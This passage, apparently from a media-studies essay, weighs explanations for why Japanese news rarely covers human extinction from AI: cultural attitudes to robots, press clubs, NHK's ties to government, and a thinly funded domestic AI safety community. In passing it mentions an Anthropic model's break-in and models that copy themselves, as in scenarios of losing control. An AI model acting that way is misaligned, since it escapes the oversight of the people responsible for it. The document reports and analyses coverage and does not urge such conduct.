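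Koga and colleagues also tested the cultural explanation more directly with their own survey. In the summer of 2020 they questioned 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden, mostly through personal and university contacts who passed the questionnaire on. The sample leaned towards young men interested in AI, so they did not try to rank the two countries. Instead, they examined whether people who held animist beliefs, or who had a favourable image of AI from popular culture, were less negative about AI.

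They rewrote the robot scale to be about AI. For example, "I would be nervous standing in front of a robot" became a statement about being near an AI device. They then sorted the answers into attitudes toward using AI now, toward a future AI with feelings or life, and toward emotional relationships with AI.

To measure animism, the researchers told people that living things have consciousness, feelings and intentions, then asked which items on a list had life in them. The list included cats, mosquitoes, the sea, the respondent's car and AI. In Japan, 44% chose at least one natural phenomenon or man-made object, compared with 26% in Sweden. So the beliefs that the cultural explanation requires were more common in Japan, at least in these two samples.

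However, the beliefs made almost no difference. The table shows the Japanese correlations. A positive number means that a higher value of the first variable goes with a more negative attitude.

| | Using AI now | A future AI with feelings or life | Emotional relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animist belief | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Thinking popular culture shows AI favourably | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
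| Fear that AI will take jobs | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Wanting AI to be humanlike | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.40 |

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's rankings. Animists were very slightly keener to befriend AI but very slightly more negative about using it. Fear of losing one's job mattered much more. The same was true in Sweden for attitudes to using AI now. Koga and colleagues concluded that similarities between the two countries were easier to find than differences.

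The evidence on films is weaker. The questionnaire asked people to tick the films and programmes that would help someone understand how AI relates to Japanese culture and tradition, and the researchers treated the number of ticks as the number watched. Someone who had seen *The Terminator* might reasonably not tick it, because they didn't think it would help with that.

A defender of the cultural explanation could also object that the survey compares individuals within Japan, and so would miss an influence they all share. If animism pervades Japanese life, it may affect even people who would never say that a car has life in it, just as people in a Christian country may absorb Christian ideas without going to church. This is a good objection, but comparisons between countries can address it, and most of them don't show the expected warmth.

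Animism doesn't necessarily make people trust objects. Koga and colleagues note that in older Shinto thinking, an object with a soul may bring a curse (祟り, *tatari*) on an owner who treats it carelessly. A culture that took this seriously might worry more than most about mistreating an intelligent machine.

### Astro Boy in the newspapers

Newspaper coverage of *Astro Boy* in the 1960s gives little sign that robot stories directly shaped the news, even though the television series had very high ratings. In *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, Kawashima found that reporters seldom drew attention to the link between Astro Boy and robots, and did not use the term 人工知能 ("artificial intelligence") when writing about the series. They treated it as a success for animation. A Yomiuri article of July 1963, for instance, described how the programme had encouraged other studios to make cartoons for television.

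Some children did associate Astro Boy with AI and robots. Hitoshi Matsubara watched the series as a boy and later became an AI researcher. Kawashima accepts that such children may have seen it that way, but doubts that society as a whole did.

Robot articles in the Yomiuri and Asahi first peaked in 2005, when a child who was eight in 1963 would have turned 50, a plausible age for a senior editor. Astro Boy's influence could therefore have taken a generation to appear. But reporters also had plenty of actual robots to write about by then, since Sony had released AIBO and robot football tournaments had become popular. The writer Hideaki Sena, whom Kawashima cites, found from Asahi article counts that interest in Astro Boy revived only after Tezuka died in 1989, so it is doubtful that the character constantly influenced Japanese thinking.

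### How Japan came to love robots

Sun accepts that Japanese fiction now portrays robots more favourably than Western fiction does, but rejects Tezuka's explanation. Sun thinks the fondness for robots developed as Japan modernised, and that people liked them for different reasons at different times.

Around 1930, Japanese newspapers and magazines marvelled at robots as a foreign curiosity, and avant-garde artists admired their metal bodies. During the war, robots were recast as weapons. In 1938 the Home Ministry issued guidelines that pushed children's magazines away from fantasy and towards accurate science, which increasingly meant tanks and aircraft. The government later blamed Japan's defeat on a lack of scientific strength. Research was reorganised under American direction, and science's part in the war received little attention. The public came to see science as a force for good, which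 favoured Astro Boy when it appeared in 1951.

Officials have at times openly promoted a robotic future, though the state's role was otherwise indirect and no ministry commissioned Astro Boy. Kawashima mentions a 1960 book, supervised by the government's Science and Technology Agency, that promised electronic housemaids, driverless cars, and even AI in parliament, the courts and the civil service. More recently, Aso used manga in a speech as finance minister to reassure people about jobs. Ueda and Kimura present the "friend feeling" as one of Japan's national strengths in a race that the United States is winning, which makes a claim about Japanese culture part of industrial strategy.

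Scholars have also been too quick to see ancient religion in new gadgets. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson wrote that the Japanese liked a toy dinosaur called Pleo because its "Reincarnation Program" let owners move its learned personality into a new body. Odori points out that an American company developed Pleo, so a religious explanation should look first to Christian ideas of rebirth. Odori also sees little evidence that the Japanese were especially fond of the toy. *Artificial Intelligence/Robots and Social Impacts* (2019), a paper on how the Japanese have talked about AI since the 1920s, calls for an end to "techno-orientalism", the habit of treating Asian technology as something exotic.

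The robot-loving image may still affect coverage, whatever its origin. An editor who thinks readers love robots may choose a cheerful robot story even if surveys show that they are nervous. Coverage of the Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s is a precedent. The project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted to build a machine that performed many logical inferences in parallel. But according to a 2017 study by Kabata that Kawashima cites, the trade ministry described a computer with eyes, ears and a mouth that would think like a human, because this helped it win a budget. Reporters believed the officials and wanted a story readers could understand, so they wrote about the humanlike computer.

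In that case the image did shape the news. But it spread because a ministry promoted it and journalists repeated it, which would have worked just as well in a country without Shinto. A fondness for cheerful robot stories also wouldn't force an editor to leave out alarming ones, since newspapers have room for both.

### Japanese machines that threaten people

Japanese fiction also has plenty of dangerous machines. Writers in the 1920s and 1930s used robots as murder weapons in detective stories. Sun describes *Mr F, the Artificial Human* (1939), by the Japanese science fiction pioneer Juza Unno, in which a Soviet scientist builds a robot that looks human and causes havoc in a city. Tezuka's early work includes violent robots that come to a bad end. In *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995), giant machines with living bodies escape their pilots' control and hurt the people they are meant to protect.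 Ito writes that the same series made Japanese children dream of becoming bionic heroes.

Few of these machines endanger the whole species. *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* notes that some robots in *Astro Boy* go berserk but never come close to threatening all of humanity. The major exception is Hayao Miyazaki's *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, in which giant artificial warriors burned down the old civilisation. Ueda and Kimura interpret one of them as a "decision-making AI" for crises that humans can't handle. At the end of the manga, Nausicaä learns that people in the distant past left a plan for remaking the world, and she refuses to cooperate. *Nausicaä* is perhaps the best-known Japanese story about who should decide humanity's future, and it is discussed in the same paper as the praise for Doraemon.

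Nobody has counted friendly and hostile robots in a proper sample of Japanese and Western fiction, so each side can pick its examples, and the choice isn't always fair. Sun treats even Isaac Asimov's obedient robots as a sign of Western anxiety, because Asimov insists so firmly that they are only tools. If both murderous and harmless robots show that the West is afraid, no Western robot could count against the theory. Ueda and Kimura include Ultraman, whose hero is an alien and not a robot, among the stories that taught the Japanese to rely on robots.

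A more promising difference is who causes the trouble in the stories. Many Japanese stories have a giant robot that is neither good nor bad, and the human controlling it determines whether it does good or harm. Mazinger Z, a giant robot from the 1970s, can make its pilot a god or a devil. People raised on such stories might worry more readily about criminals and hostile states misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. That would match the emphasis on misuse in the editorials on the government's AI plan, but it is only a guess, and British and American newspapers also write about misuse.

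### From robots to software

The AI that most researchers worry about has no face and might run on thousands of computers at once. People's affection for AIBO is weak evidence of how they would feel about such a system.

Koga and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, though they weren't trying to test it. Among their Japanese respondents, attitudes to emotional relationships with AI had a correlation of −0.01 with attitudes to using AI now, compared with 0.29 in Sweden. Japanese respondents who would happily make friends with an AI were therefore about as likely as others to be nervous about AI devices. The researchers also asked one question about losing control, which was whether AI would come to rule society, but they left it out of the final set because the answers overlapped with two of the three attitudes they were measuring.

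Affection for robots might even make the danger harder to notice. Sun describes Astro Boy as a type of robot that is more capable than humans and has its own will, but acts to fulfil human wishes. People who warn about existential risk would accept that AI could have the first two features, but they worry that nobody knows how to guarantee the third, which is largely a given in the Astro Boy stories.

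People who love friendly robots can still see how hard it is to give an AI the right values. Ueda and Kimura write that building a real Doraemon, the robot cat from the cartoon, would require solving the technical problem of how to give an AI values and the ethical problem of which values to choose. They add that humanity has argued about ethics for thousands of years without finding the right answer. These two problems are close to what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem.

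They then treat the danger of extinction rather lightly. They call it the most extreme of the risks people mention, but object that talk of AI threatening humanity blurs the difference between today's specialised systems and general AI. The distinction is fair, but it does little to settle whether the danger is real, since they also report predictions that general AI will arrive by about 2030.

The cultural explanation might be stronger if it relied on religion rather than friendly robots. Fear of superintelligence requires people to imagine a mind far above their own, and Ueda and Kimura say that the Japanese, who are used to many gods, are unfamiliar with the idea of a transcendent being. Odori traces the idea of the singularity to Jewish and Christian beliefs that history is moving towards a final transformation, and cites the information scholar Toru Nishigaki, who also links it with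 monotheism. If they are right, Japanese editors might see warnings about superintelligence as part of a religious tradition they don't share.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and some cases don't fit it easily. The businessman Tetsuzo Matsumoto, for example, had no trouble imagining a mind above humanity. In a 2017 book whose title means "The day AI becomes a god", he argued that people could accept AI as a new god without much difficulty. According to Odori, he also thought that making democracy work would require handing political power to AI.

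## Do press clubs and reliance on official sources explain it?

Press clubs are a more concrete explanation than religion or Astro Boy, because anyone can trace how news passes through them from a ministry to a front page. Critics say the clubs make reporters so dependent on officials that they mostly relay what officials tell them. On this account, Japanese coverage of AI dwells on growth and labour because the ministries do, and seldom mentions extinction because no ministry has raised it. That probably explains much of the routine news about AI policy, but it explains far less well why newspapers would not cover a subject that people in San Francisco and London discuss in public.

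### Inside a press club

A press club (記者クラブ, *kisha kurabu*) consists of reporters from different outlets who cover the same ministry, police force or group of companies. Japan has hundreds of them. The members are organisations, chiefly the national dailies, Kyodo, Jiji, NHK, the commercial networks and the larger regional papers, and an outsider normally needs their consent to join. According to The Japan Times' *Press clubs exclusive access to pipelines for info* (2007), mainstream news organisations consider membership essential because the clubs give easy access to information from central and local government and business associations.

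The ministry provides a room in its building, usually cheaply or for free. Each outlet has a desk there, where its reporter may spend most of the working day. Press officers leave printed announcements in the members' pigeonholes, a practice called 投げ込み (*nagekomi*, "throwing in"). If the subject is complicated, the official in charge comes to the room to explain it. Members also attend the minister's press conferences and talk to senior officials off the record. *Japanese journalists under pressure*, by the American press freedom group CPJ, describes exclusive access to these anonymous sources as one of the clubs' main privileges. It also reports that Japan's newspaper union wanted to open press conferences to non-members.

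Embargoes control when club members can publish. A ministry might give the club an 80-page report on AI in hospitals on Tuesday, on condition that nobody publishes anything before five o'clock on Thursday, which gives reporters time to read it and call a doctor. Members also make similar agreements among themselves. Under a "blackboard agreement" (黒板協定, *kokuban kyōtei*), once a coming announcement is on the club's noticeboard, no member may publish the news early. An outlet that breaks an agreement can lose its place at briefings for weeks, and the club can suspend or expel it. Rival newspapers often impose the punishment, because they lost the story.

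Reporters also change beats often. A new recruit typically starts in a regional bureau covering the police, moves to head office after several years, and then changes press clubs every year or two. A reporter who comes to the communications ministry from covering a prefectural police headquarters will welcome an official's explanation of "physical AI" and won't easily notice what it leaves out.

The Japanese term for the resulting news is 発表報道 (*happyō hōdō*, "announcement journalism"), reporting that largely relays what officials or companies announce. The political scientist Laurie Freeman called the arrangement an "information cartel" in *Closing the Shop* (2000), the standard English-language study. Firms in a cartel agree to limit what they sell, and Freeman argued that Japanese news organisations, which ought to compete, similarly limit what they report and who can report it. The comparison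 fits embargoes and blackboard agreements well, but it fits less well when a newspaper finds a story outside the club, because the club's rules don't cover it.

### The clubs' defenders and critics

Nihon Shinbun Kyokai, the newspaper publishers' association, defends the system. Its *Kisha Club Guidelines* (2002, partly revised in 2006) describe the clubs as voluntary associations of journalists who regularly cover public bodies. The association argues that reporters acting together can force reluctant officials to disclose information, and that their constant presence lets them watch those in power. Clubs can also agree to hold back news that would put a life at risk, such as news of a kidnapping. The argument about disclosure has some force, because a ministry can ignore one freelancer more easily than fifteen news organisations with reporters in the building.

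The association also says the clubs should be open, but their practice varies. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs lets registered foreign journalists attend press conferences and ask questions, and provides interpreters when the minister speaks. State Media Monitor, which tracks government influence on the media, reports that some clubs at courts, prosecutors' offices and the health ministry admit freelancers. Others have been stricter. *Journalists barred from anti-nuclear protest coverage* (Reporters Without Borders, 2012) reports that three freelancers went to court in October 2012 after trying since June to enter the parliamentary press club's building, which had the best view of the weekly protests against nuclear power.

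Reporters Without Borders (RSF) regularly criticises the press clubs in its yearly ranking of press freedom. *Japan ranks worst among G7 in 2025 world press freedom rankings* (Japan Today, 2025) reports RSF's view that the clubs encouraged self-censorship and discriminated against foreign journalists. RSF also said that the government and companies "routinely exert pressure" on the managers of mainstream media, and named corruption and sexual harassment as subjects that journalists avoid, according to The Japan Times (2025). Those subjects embarrass powerful people in Japan. It isn't clear why a Japanese editor would censor a warning about an AI laboratory in California, which would embarrass almost nobody in Tokyo.

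Japan ranked 62nd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, and the United States ranked 64th, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ranks 62nd in Press Freedom* (2026). The American press regularly reports warnings that AI could cause human extinction, so a poor press freedom ranking can't explain why the Japanese press would not. If Japan's press is unusual in a way that matters here, the cause must be more specific, such as how reporters find their stories.

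### From a briefing to a story about AI

Suppose the Cabinet Office is about to revise its AI plan. Officials give the press club a draft and a two-page summary, and someone from the office that wrote the draft takes questions. A reporter with two hours before the deadline writes up the main points, roughly in the summary's order, then calls a professor who sat on the government's advisory panel. For criticism, the reporter turns to an opposition politician or an industry association.

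Extinction can be missing from the story without anyone suppressing it, because the summary doesn't mention it and the people the reporter calls have no reason to bring it up. The story may still say a good deal about risk, but the risks will mostly be those in the summary. Jiji's short reports on the AI plan look much like this, though nobody has shown that the stories in the national dailies do.

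Company news can also spread through press clubs. Listed companies hand out their results and announcements at the Tokyo Stock Exchange's press club, the Kabuto Club, so news of a telephone company's new language model can reach business desks across Tokyo on the same afternoon. Reporters covering a launch have a date, a photograph and an executive to quote, which they lack for a danger that may be years away until somebody resigns over it or testifies about it.

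Falling staff numbers make ready-made news more tempting. According to the newspaper association, the number of reporters fell from 20,979 in 2004 to 15,434 in 2024, a drop of 26%. Those who remain have just as many ministries to cover and less time to look for stories that nobody has announced. Katsu Tsunoda, the Asahi's president, presented these figures at a university conference in March 2025, in a talk called *AI時代のジャーナリズム* ("Journalism in the age of AI"). He also listed "monitoring AI" as one of journalism's tasks, alongside using AI and sending reporters out to gather news. The Asahi's management evidently saw its job as more than publicising the technology, but a slide heading doesn't show how many reporters were monitoring AI.

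Reporters outside Japan also rely on officials. Leon Sigal's 1973 study of The New York Times and The Washington Post found that more than half of their stories came through routine channels such as press conferences and official proceedings. Japan's press clubs may strengthen this habit, but anyone who uses them to explain the coverage has to show by how much. The clubs also no longer control access to documents such as the AI plan, which anyone can download from the Cabinet Office's website. Membership now mainly lets reporters talk to the people who wrote the plan.

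### The computer that was supposed to think like a person

The best direct case of officials shaping Japanese news about AI comes from the 1980s, in coverage of the Fifth Generation computer project. Hisatoshi Kabata's study of that coverage appeared in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal in November 2017. The English contents page, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 32 No.6 (Nov. 2017)* (2017), lists it as "Accurate and Easy-to-Understand Representation in Journalism". It was one of four articles in a special issue on AI in the eyes of the mass media, which also included an earlier version of Kawashima's newspaper counts.

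The trade ministry started the project to give Japan a computer technology of its own. The first four generations of computers differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits, but the fifth was supposed to differ in how it worked. An ordinary computer carries out a list of instructions one after another, while the new machine would reason from facts and rules. If it had the facts that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it would conclude that Hana is Yui's grandmother. Real problems might involve thousands of such steps, so many processors would work on them at once. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, wanted to build this "parallel inference machine".

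The official language was grander from the start. *第5世代のコンピュータ* (1982), a summary of the fifth-generation computer plan by the computer promotion body JIPDEC, said that computers had become something like society's central nervous system, and that the form society had taken since the first industrial revolution was about to change. The ruling party's 2026 white paper similarly compared AI to steam and electricity.

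According to Kawashima's summary of Kabata's study in *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, newspapers repeated the ministry's promise of a humanlike computer. Their readers would have had a poor idea of what Fuchi was building.

Engineers did build Fuchi's machine. The project cost about 54 billion yen over 11 years and ended in 1992, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, a history site run by Japan's main computing society. It produced five models of the parallel inference machine. The museum describes two of them, the larger of which had 512 processors. According to the museum, the system was the fastest and largest of its kind in the world at the time. The official final evaluation of March 1993 has a section on parallel symbol processing, which was Fuchi's subject. The project never produced the computer that could see, listen and think. A journalist who had reported the narrower aim in 1982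 would have described the result quite accurately.

In Kabata's case, newspapers used a ministry's description of an AI project instead of that of the scientist in charge, whom they could have asked. This is close to what critics of announcement journalism say happens. But following the ministry led the press to exaggerate what AI could do, whereas the claim about existential risk is that the press plays it down. The ministry described a computer that thinks like a person, which is more frightening than the fast logic machine the scientist described. If a ministry warned about AI, newspapers would presumably repeat the warning too.

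The case also doesn't separate the effect of press clubs from other causes. In the summary, Kawashima blames officials' claims and the wish to be clear, and science reporters everywhere share that wish. Americans outside the press club system were also excited by Japan's project. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, in which they warned that the project threatened American leadership in computing.

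### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the government promoted it, large companies depended on it, and it turned out to be dangerous. If press clubs lead reporters to play down the dangers of technology, we would expect reporters to have played down the dangers of nuclear power.

Critics' best evidence comes from the reporting of the Fukushima accident. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, a spokesman for the nuclear regulator said that fuel in a reactor might be melting. The regulator soon replaced him, and officials began to speak of "core damage". The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not acknowledge a meltdown until May. In 2016, an inquiry commissioned by TEPCO found that the company's president at the time of the accident had told staff not to use the word. Critics accuse the big news organisations of following the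 official vocabulary during those two months. CPJ's *Kisha Clubs* describes how freelancers founded the Free Press Association of Japan in April 2011 because they were dissatisfied with their access to officials.

Reporters covering the Fukushima accident depended on officials partly because nobody else could see inside the plant. But when an AI researcher resigns and explains why on social media, a journalist in Tokyo can read the warning as soon as an official can.

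Editorials about nuclear power support the critics much less. In *朝日新聞と読売新聞の社説における原発報道の論調とフレーム*, a Waseda University study of tone and frames, Nawa and Nakamura found 1,000 Asahi and Yomiuri editorials that mentioned nuclear plants between 11 March 2011 and the end of 2013. They coded every second one for its position on whether Japan should keep nuclear power.

| Position on keeping nuclear power | Asahi (285 editorials) | Yomiuri (215 editorials) |
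|---|---|---|
| None stated | 180 (63%) | 118 (55%) |
| Against | 98 (34%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Mixed | 5 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| For | 2 (1%) | 92 (43%) |

The Asahi and the Yomiuri had reporters in the same press clubs, yet their editorials increasingly took opposite sides on nuclear power. The share of Asahi editorials against it rose from 19% in 2011 to 46% in 2013, and the share of Yomiuri editorials in favour rose from 27% to 52%.

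The coding was only moderately reliable. Nawa and Nakamura asked four students to code 84 of the editorials independently, and the five sets of answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, just below the level usually thought acceptable for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement involved the "mixed" category, which covered only nine editorials. A few miscoded articles would not close the gap between 98 and 2.

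To find the frames, a program took the 61 most frequent words and grouped those that tended to occur in the same paragraphs. One group, which included "people", "residents" and "evacuation", formed the evacuation frame. An editorial had this frame if it used at least half of the group's words in the required combination. The frame appeared in 18% of the Asahi's editorials and 12% of the Yomiuri's. The Yomiuri focused more on the economy and energy policy, which appeared in 39% of its editorials and 19% of the Asahi's. So one of Japan's biggest newspapers could treat a dangerous technology mainly as an economic question while its closest rival treated the danger as a reason to stop using it.

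Nawa and Nakamura review earlier studies showing that the disagreement took time to develop. Kitahara (2011) found that both papers supported the peaceful use of nuclear power between 1954 and 1965, although the Asahi thought the government was moving too fast. The Yomiuri had a closer connection than any press club could provide, because its owner, Matsutaro Shoriki, became the first chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1956.

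Oyama (1999) then followed the Asahi's editorials up to 1998, using frames that two American researchers had devised. The "progress" frame, in which nuclear power is a promising source of energy, declined from the 1970s, and two others took its place. In one, called "runaway", nuclear power is a dangerous, unfinished technology that people can't control. In the other, those responsible must answer to the public.

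The "runaway" frame is the nearest thing in these studies to a warning about losing control of AI, and the Asahi, a leading member of the press clubs, was using it decades before Fukushima. Membership evidently did not stop the paper's editorial writers from presenting a technology the government favoured as uncontrollable. It may have affected the news pages more, because editorial writers are senior journalists at head office who don't depend on a ministry's daily briefings. Nawa and Nakamura also point out that Oyama reported no check on the reliability of the coding.

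Going beyond official sources can be risky for a newspaper. After the Fukushima disaster, the Asahi expanded its investigative reporting, and in May 2014 it obtained the confidential testimony of the plant's manager. It reported that most of the workers had fled against orders, but retracted the story that September, and the newspaper's president resigned. An editor who remembers this might prefer a dull story attributed to a ministry to a frightening one without official backing. But reporting a famous American executive's warning about extinction carries little of that risk, because the newspaper only has to quote the executive correctly.

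### NHK and the government

NHK is closer to the state than the newspapers are. The law sets its remit, parliament approves its budget every year, and the prime minister, with parliament's consent, appoints the governors who choose its president. In 2014 a new president, Katsuto Momii, said NHK could hardly say "left" in its international broadcasts when the government said "right". Two years later, after earthquakes in Kumamoto, Momii told staff to base reports about nuclear plants on official announcements to avoid worrying people needlessly. His instruction applied the principle of announcement journalism directly to a technological danger, and no press club was involved.

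In *Broadcasting Politics in Japan* (2000), the political scientist Ellis Krauss described an older version of the same tendency at NHK, whose main evening news gave unusual prominence to the national bureaucracy and tended to present officials as neutral managers of the country's problems. Commercial television offered an alternative from 1985, when TV Asahi started *News Station*, whose presenter commented on the news and made fun of politicians. The correspondent who argued in September 2026 that AI companies should slow down worked for TV Asahi. That may be a coincidence, but Krauss's account suggests that such an opinion would be more likely to appear on TV Asahi than on NHK's evening news.

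NHK's programmes are not all alike, however. In May 2011 its educational channel broadcast a documentary in which scientists and programme-makers mapped radioactive contamination around Fukushima themselves. NHK's documentary side also produced the AI series with "angel or devil?" in its title. If official caution affects NHK's treatment of existential risk, it probably affects the seven o'clock news most. Anyone with access to NHK's archive could fairly easily compare the news with the documentaries.

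### News from outside the clubs

The main objection to the press-club explanation is that no Japanese club covers the companies that build the most powerful AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own reports in English, and their executives talk to American journalists or post on social media. A Tokyo newspaper can get this news from its American bureau, from agency copy or from the posts themselves. Nikkei has also owned the Financial Times since 2015 and regularly publishes translations of its articles, so it could run a British columnist's piece on human extinction without consulting a ministry.

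Reporters can also practise announcement journalism outside the press clubs, for example by rewriting a press release from OpenAI, which opened a Tokyo office in 2024. The habit of relying on announcements might therefore affect AI coverage more than the clubs do. But some foreign AI companies announce dangers as well as products. A reporter who relayed everything Anthropic published in 2026 would have written about a break-in by one of its models, a call to slow down and a delay to its next model.

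Some Japanese technology reporters do know something about AI. Ikuya Tanaka, an Asahi journalist, gave a lecture at the University of Tokyo in 2020 called *人工知能・情報技術がもたらす希望と不安* ("The hopes and anxieties that AI and information technology bring"). Tanaka had covered companies such as NTT and Sony as an economics reporter, and universities and research institutes as a science reporter. Someone with that background could recognise an argument about losing control of AI and would know whom to ask about it. In the lecture slides, Tanaka describes the job as finding out what is impressive about a technology and what its social and economic impact will be. That view of the job may explain the slant of technology reporting better than any embargo rule does.

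Nikkei's output is also too large to come mainly from ministries. Nasuno, in *第3次AIブームと企業におけるAIの活用*, searched Nikkei's website for articles containing "AI" and found 574 from 2015 and 5,662 from 2018, a tenfold rise in three years. The later figure is nearly 16 articles a day. Many of them must mention AI only in passing, and many others presumably began as company announcements, but officials can't have supplied more than a fraction. (The count fell to 5,099 in 2020. Because Nasuno searched for the short form "AI", this suggests that the decline Kawashima found after 2018 wasn't only a matter of newspapers dropping the longer term.)

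Magazines and websites have less reason to protect a relationship with a ministry. Weekly magazines are known for breaking scandals that club members had heard about but not printed. If the clubs were what kept extinction out of the news, outlets that don't rely on them should mention it more often. The autumn's articles fit this, since only two of the nine came from the big networks. But the dailies' paywalls would skew the sample this way even if the clubs made no difference.

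Reporting from outside the clubs doesn't necessarily give a darker view of AI, either. In July 2026 Nikkei Business, a weekly magazine, directly interviewed someone who said that live translation on a screen let an audience follow a speaker's gestures as well as the words. The interviewee called this "assistive intelligence" and gave it as the reason for being "so optimistic", according to the transcript published by archive.tw (2026).

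### Does coverage follow the ministries?

If officials largely determine what Japanese reporters write about AI, a danger should become more prominent in the news after a ministry raises it. Coverage in the summer of 2026 is consistent with this. When the government made misuse and powerful new models a priority in its draft plan, Jiji led its report with them. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other new models had already alarmed people in many countries, so officials and journalists may both have been reacting to the same events. A clearer test would be whether a danger becomes more prominent after a ministry raises it in a month with no other alarming AI news.

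Ten years earlier, the order seems to have been reversed. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) wrote in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial intelligence and ethics") that the media were already discussing every day whether AI would take people's jobs. They presented this, along with a fatal Tesla crash and a Microsoft chatbot that had praised Hitler, as background to a new debate on ethics. Their academic society had set up an ethics committee in 2014. A communications ministry institute held meetings in 2015, and a Cabinet Office panel followed in May 2016. Job loss is a more familiar fear than extinction, but journalists evidently wrote about it before the Cabinet Office took it up.

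The panel received the article as a reference paper. The article named two American organisations concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The latter's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one of the best-known people to warn of extinction. So officials had a published reference to the subject a decade before the warnings of 2026. A reporter could have followed it up, because the paper is on the Cabinet Office's website.

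In October 2023, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led as chair of the G7, produced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code asks them to look out for biological and nuclear dangers, and for models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-copying is a standard step in scenarios where people lose control of AI, and the Japanese government was proud of the code. If reliance on press clubs and official sources explains why Japanese news says little about existential risk, stories that week should have mentioned self-copying. Nobody has counted how many did. If most left it out, something other than dependence on officials must have led reporters to ignore an official source.

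In September 2026, TBS reported the danger of extinction within two days of a resignation in America, without a Japanese official in the story. This counts against any strong version of the explanation. A weaker version could still be true, in which reporters readily relay a foreign warning but need a domestic source to turn it into a Japanese story. As this version predicts, neither TBS nor TV Asahi quoted a domestic source.

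Records of the chief cabinet secretary's press conferences could help show whether official reticence or reporters' own choices explain the lack of further stories. The secretary, the government's main spokesman, takes questions from the Cabinet press club twice on most weekdays, and the government publishes a record of the answers. The records from 8 September onwards could be checked for questions about AI and human survival. If reporters asked and got a bland reply, official reticence would be a plausible explanation. If nobody asked, the reporters had the access that critics of the clubs complain about but chose to ask about other subjects.

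## Do too few people in Japan raise the alarm?

According to one explanation, Japanese journalists seldom write about human extinction from AI because hardly anyone in Japan with enough standing to be quoted presses them to cover it. A reporter can more easily turn a warning from San Francisco into a Japanese story if a professor in Tokyo will explain or dispute it, and more easily still if the professor calls the newsroom first. This explanation would fit the television reports of September 2026, which relayed American warnings and quoted nobody in Japan.

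The explanation works only if AI risk advocates are few or obscure and the experts whom journalists call do not raise extinction themselves. The shortage of advocates must also cause the thin coverage rather than result from it.

### Eighty events and hardly any salaries

People in Japan have met to discuss AI safety since 2018, and more regularly since AI Safety Tokyo was founded in January 2023. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of that group, gave the fullest account of this community in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers. Koskinen spent about 120 hours reviewing the finances and grant applications of Japanese groups and independent researchers. The groups, most of which rely on volunteers, held around 80 events in a year and an annual international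 conference that began in 2023. In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford because Tokyo had no funded organisations to keep it. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only tiny ones for hiring venues succeeded.

Koskinen openly uses the post to ask for money, about $2.1 million, and thinks Japanese groups could hire some 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. At the post's own estimate of $60,000 a person, 45 people would cost $2.7 million, so Koskinen presumably expects some of them to have other income. Koskinen, who as a fundraiser has a reason to describe the field as neglected, also writes that existential risks from AI are "almost unheard of" among politicians and the public. This is probably an overstatement about the public, since at least two in five Japanese respondents told Deltapoll in 2023 that the risk of extinction should be a global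 priority.

The group with the best academic connections is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN, and has built a robot that runs biology experiments by itself. Its directors include Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo. In his June conference slides, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) counted about 100 active members in ALIGN's online workspace and noted "relatively little attention" in Japan to the long-term risks of AI. The slides date ALIGN's establishment to September 2024, which must be a planned launch or a mistake, because the group was already running webinars and a contest for scenarios about superintelligence.

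Takahashi set ALIGN the goal of making AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within a year and a half, or by about the end of 2025. If Koskinen is even roughly right, ALIGN missed that goal. But its leaders include a RIKEN scientist and a University of Tokyo researcher, and Japanese newspapers quote people like that all the time, so they aren't too obscure for a science reporter.

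### Advocates who talk about living together

Some Japanese advocates also describe the problem in a way that wouldn't produce a story about extinction. On 13 June 2025 one of them published an "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto" and began collecting signatures. The version reproduced by the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which became part of ALIGN in January 2026, states the belief that humanity's best route to a lasting future is for humans and AIs to flourish together, protecting each other's well-being and "averting catastrophic risks". Yamakawa has similarly proposed a research field called "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", which would study how people could adapt to and survive in a world dominated by superintelligent AI. Its premise is more alarming than that of most American warnings, but its name suggests coexistence.

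A reporter who interviewed these people might well write about how humans and machines can get along. Six days after the manifesto appeared, The Japan Times ran a similar piece in English, a commentary on a Japanese researcher who wanted to rethink AI safety as an effort to make machines into valued colleagues. The Indian broadcaster NDTV carried the same piece under a headline about making the robot "your colleague, not overlord". The commentary mentioned the 2023 extinction statement, but as background to a more hopeful idea. A coder looking for existential-risk framing would probably have excluded the piece.

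An earlier Japanese-language appeal was milder still. In April 2023 the internet pioneer David Farber and the social scientist Shumpei Kumon published a proposal on AI policy through Keio University. They welcomed further development of AI, hoping it would help with poverty, conflict and disease, but said its risks were as great as its potential. They called for continuous analysis of the risks and international cooperation to manage them, which may have given news editors little to report.

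### A safety institute for businesses

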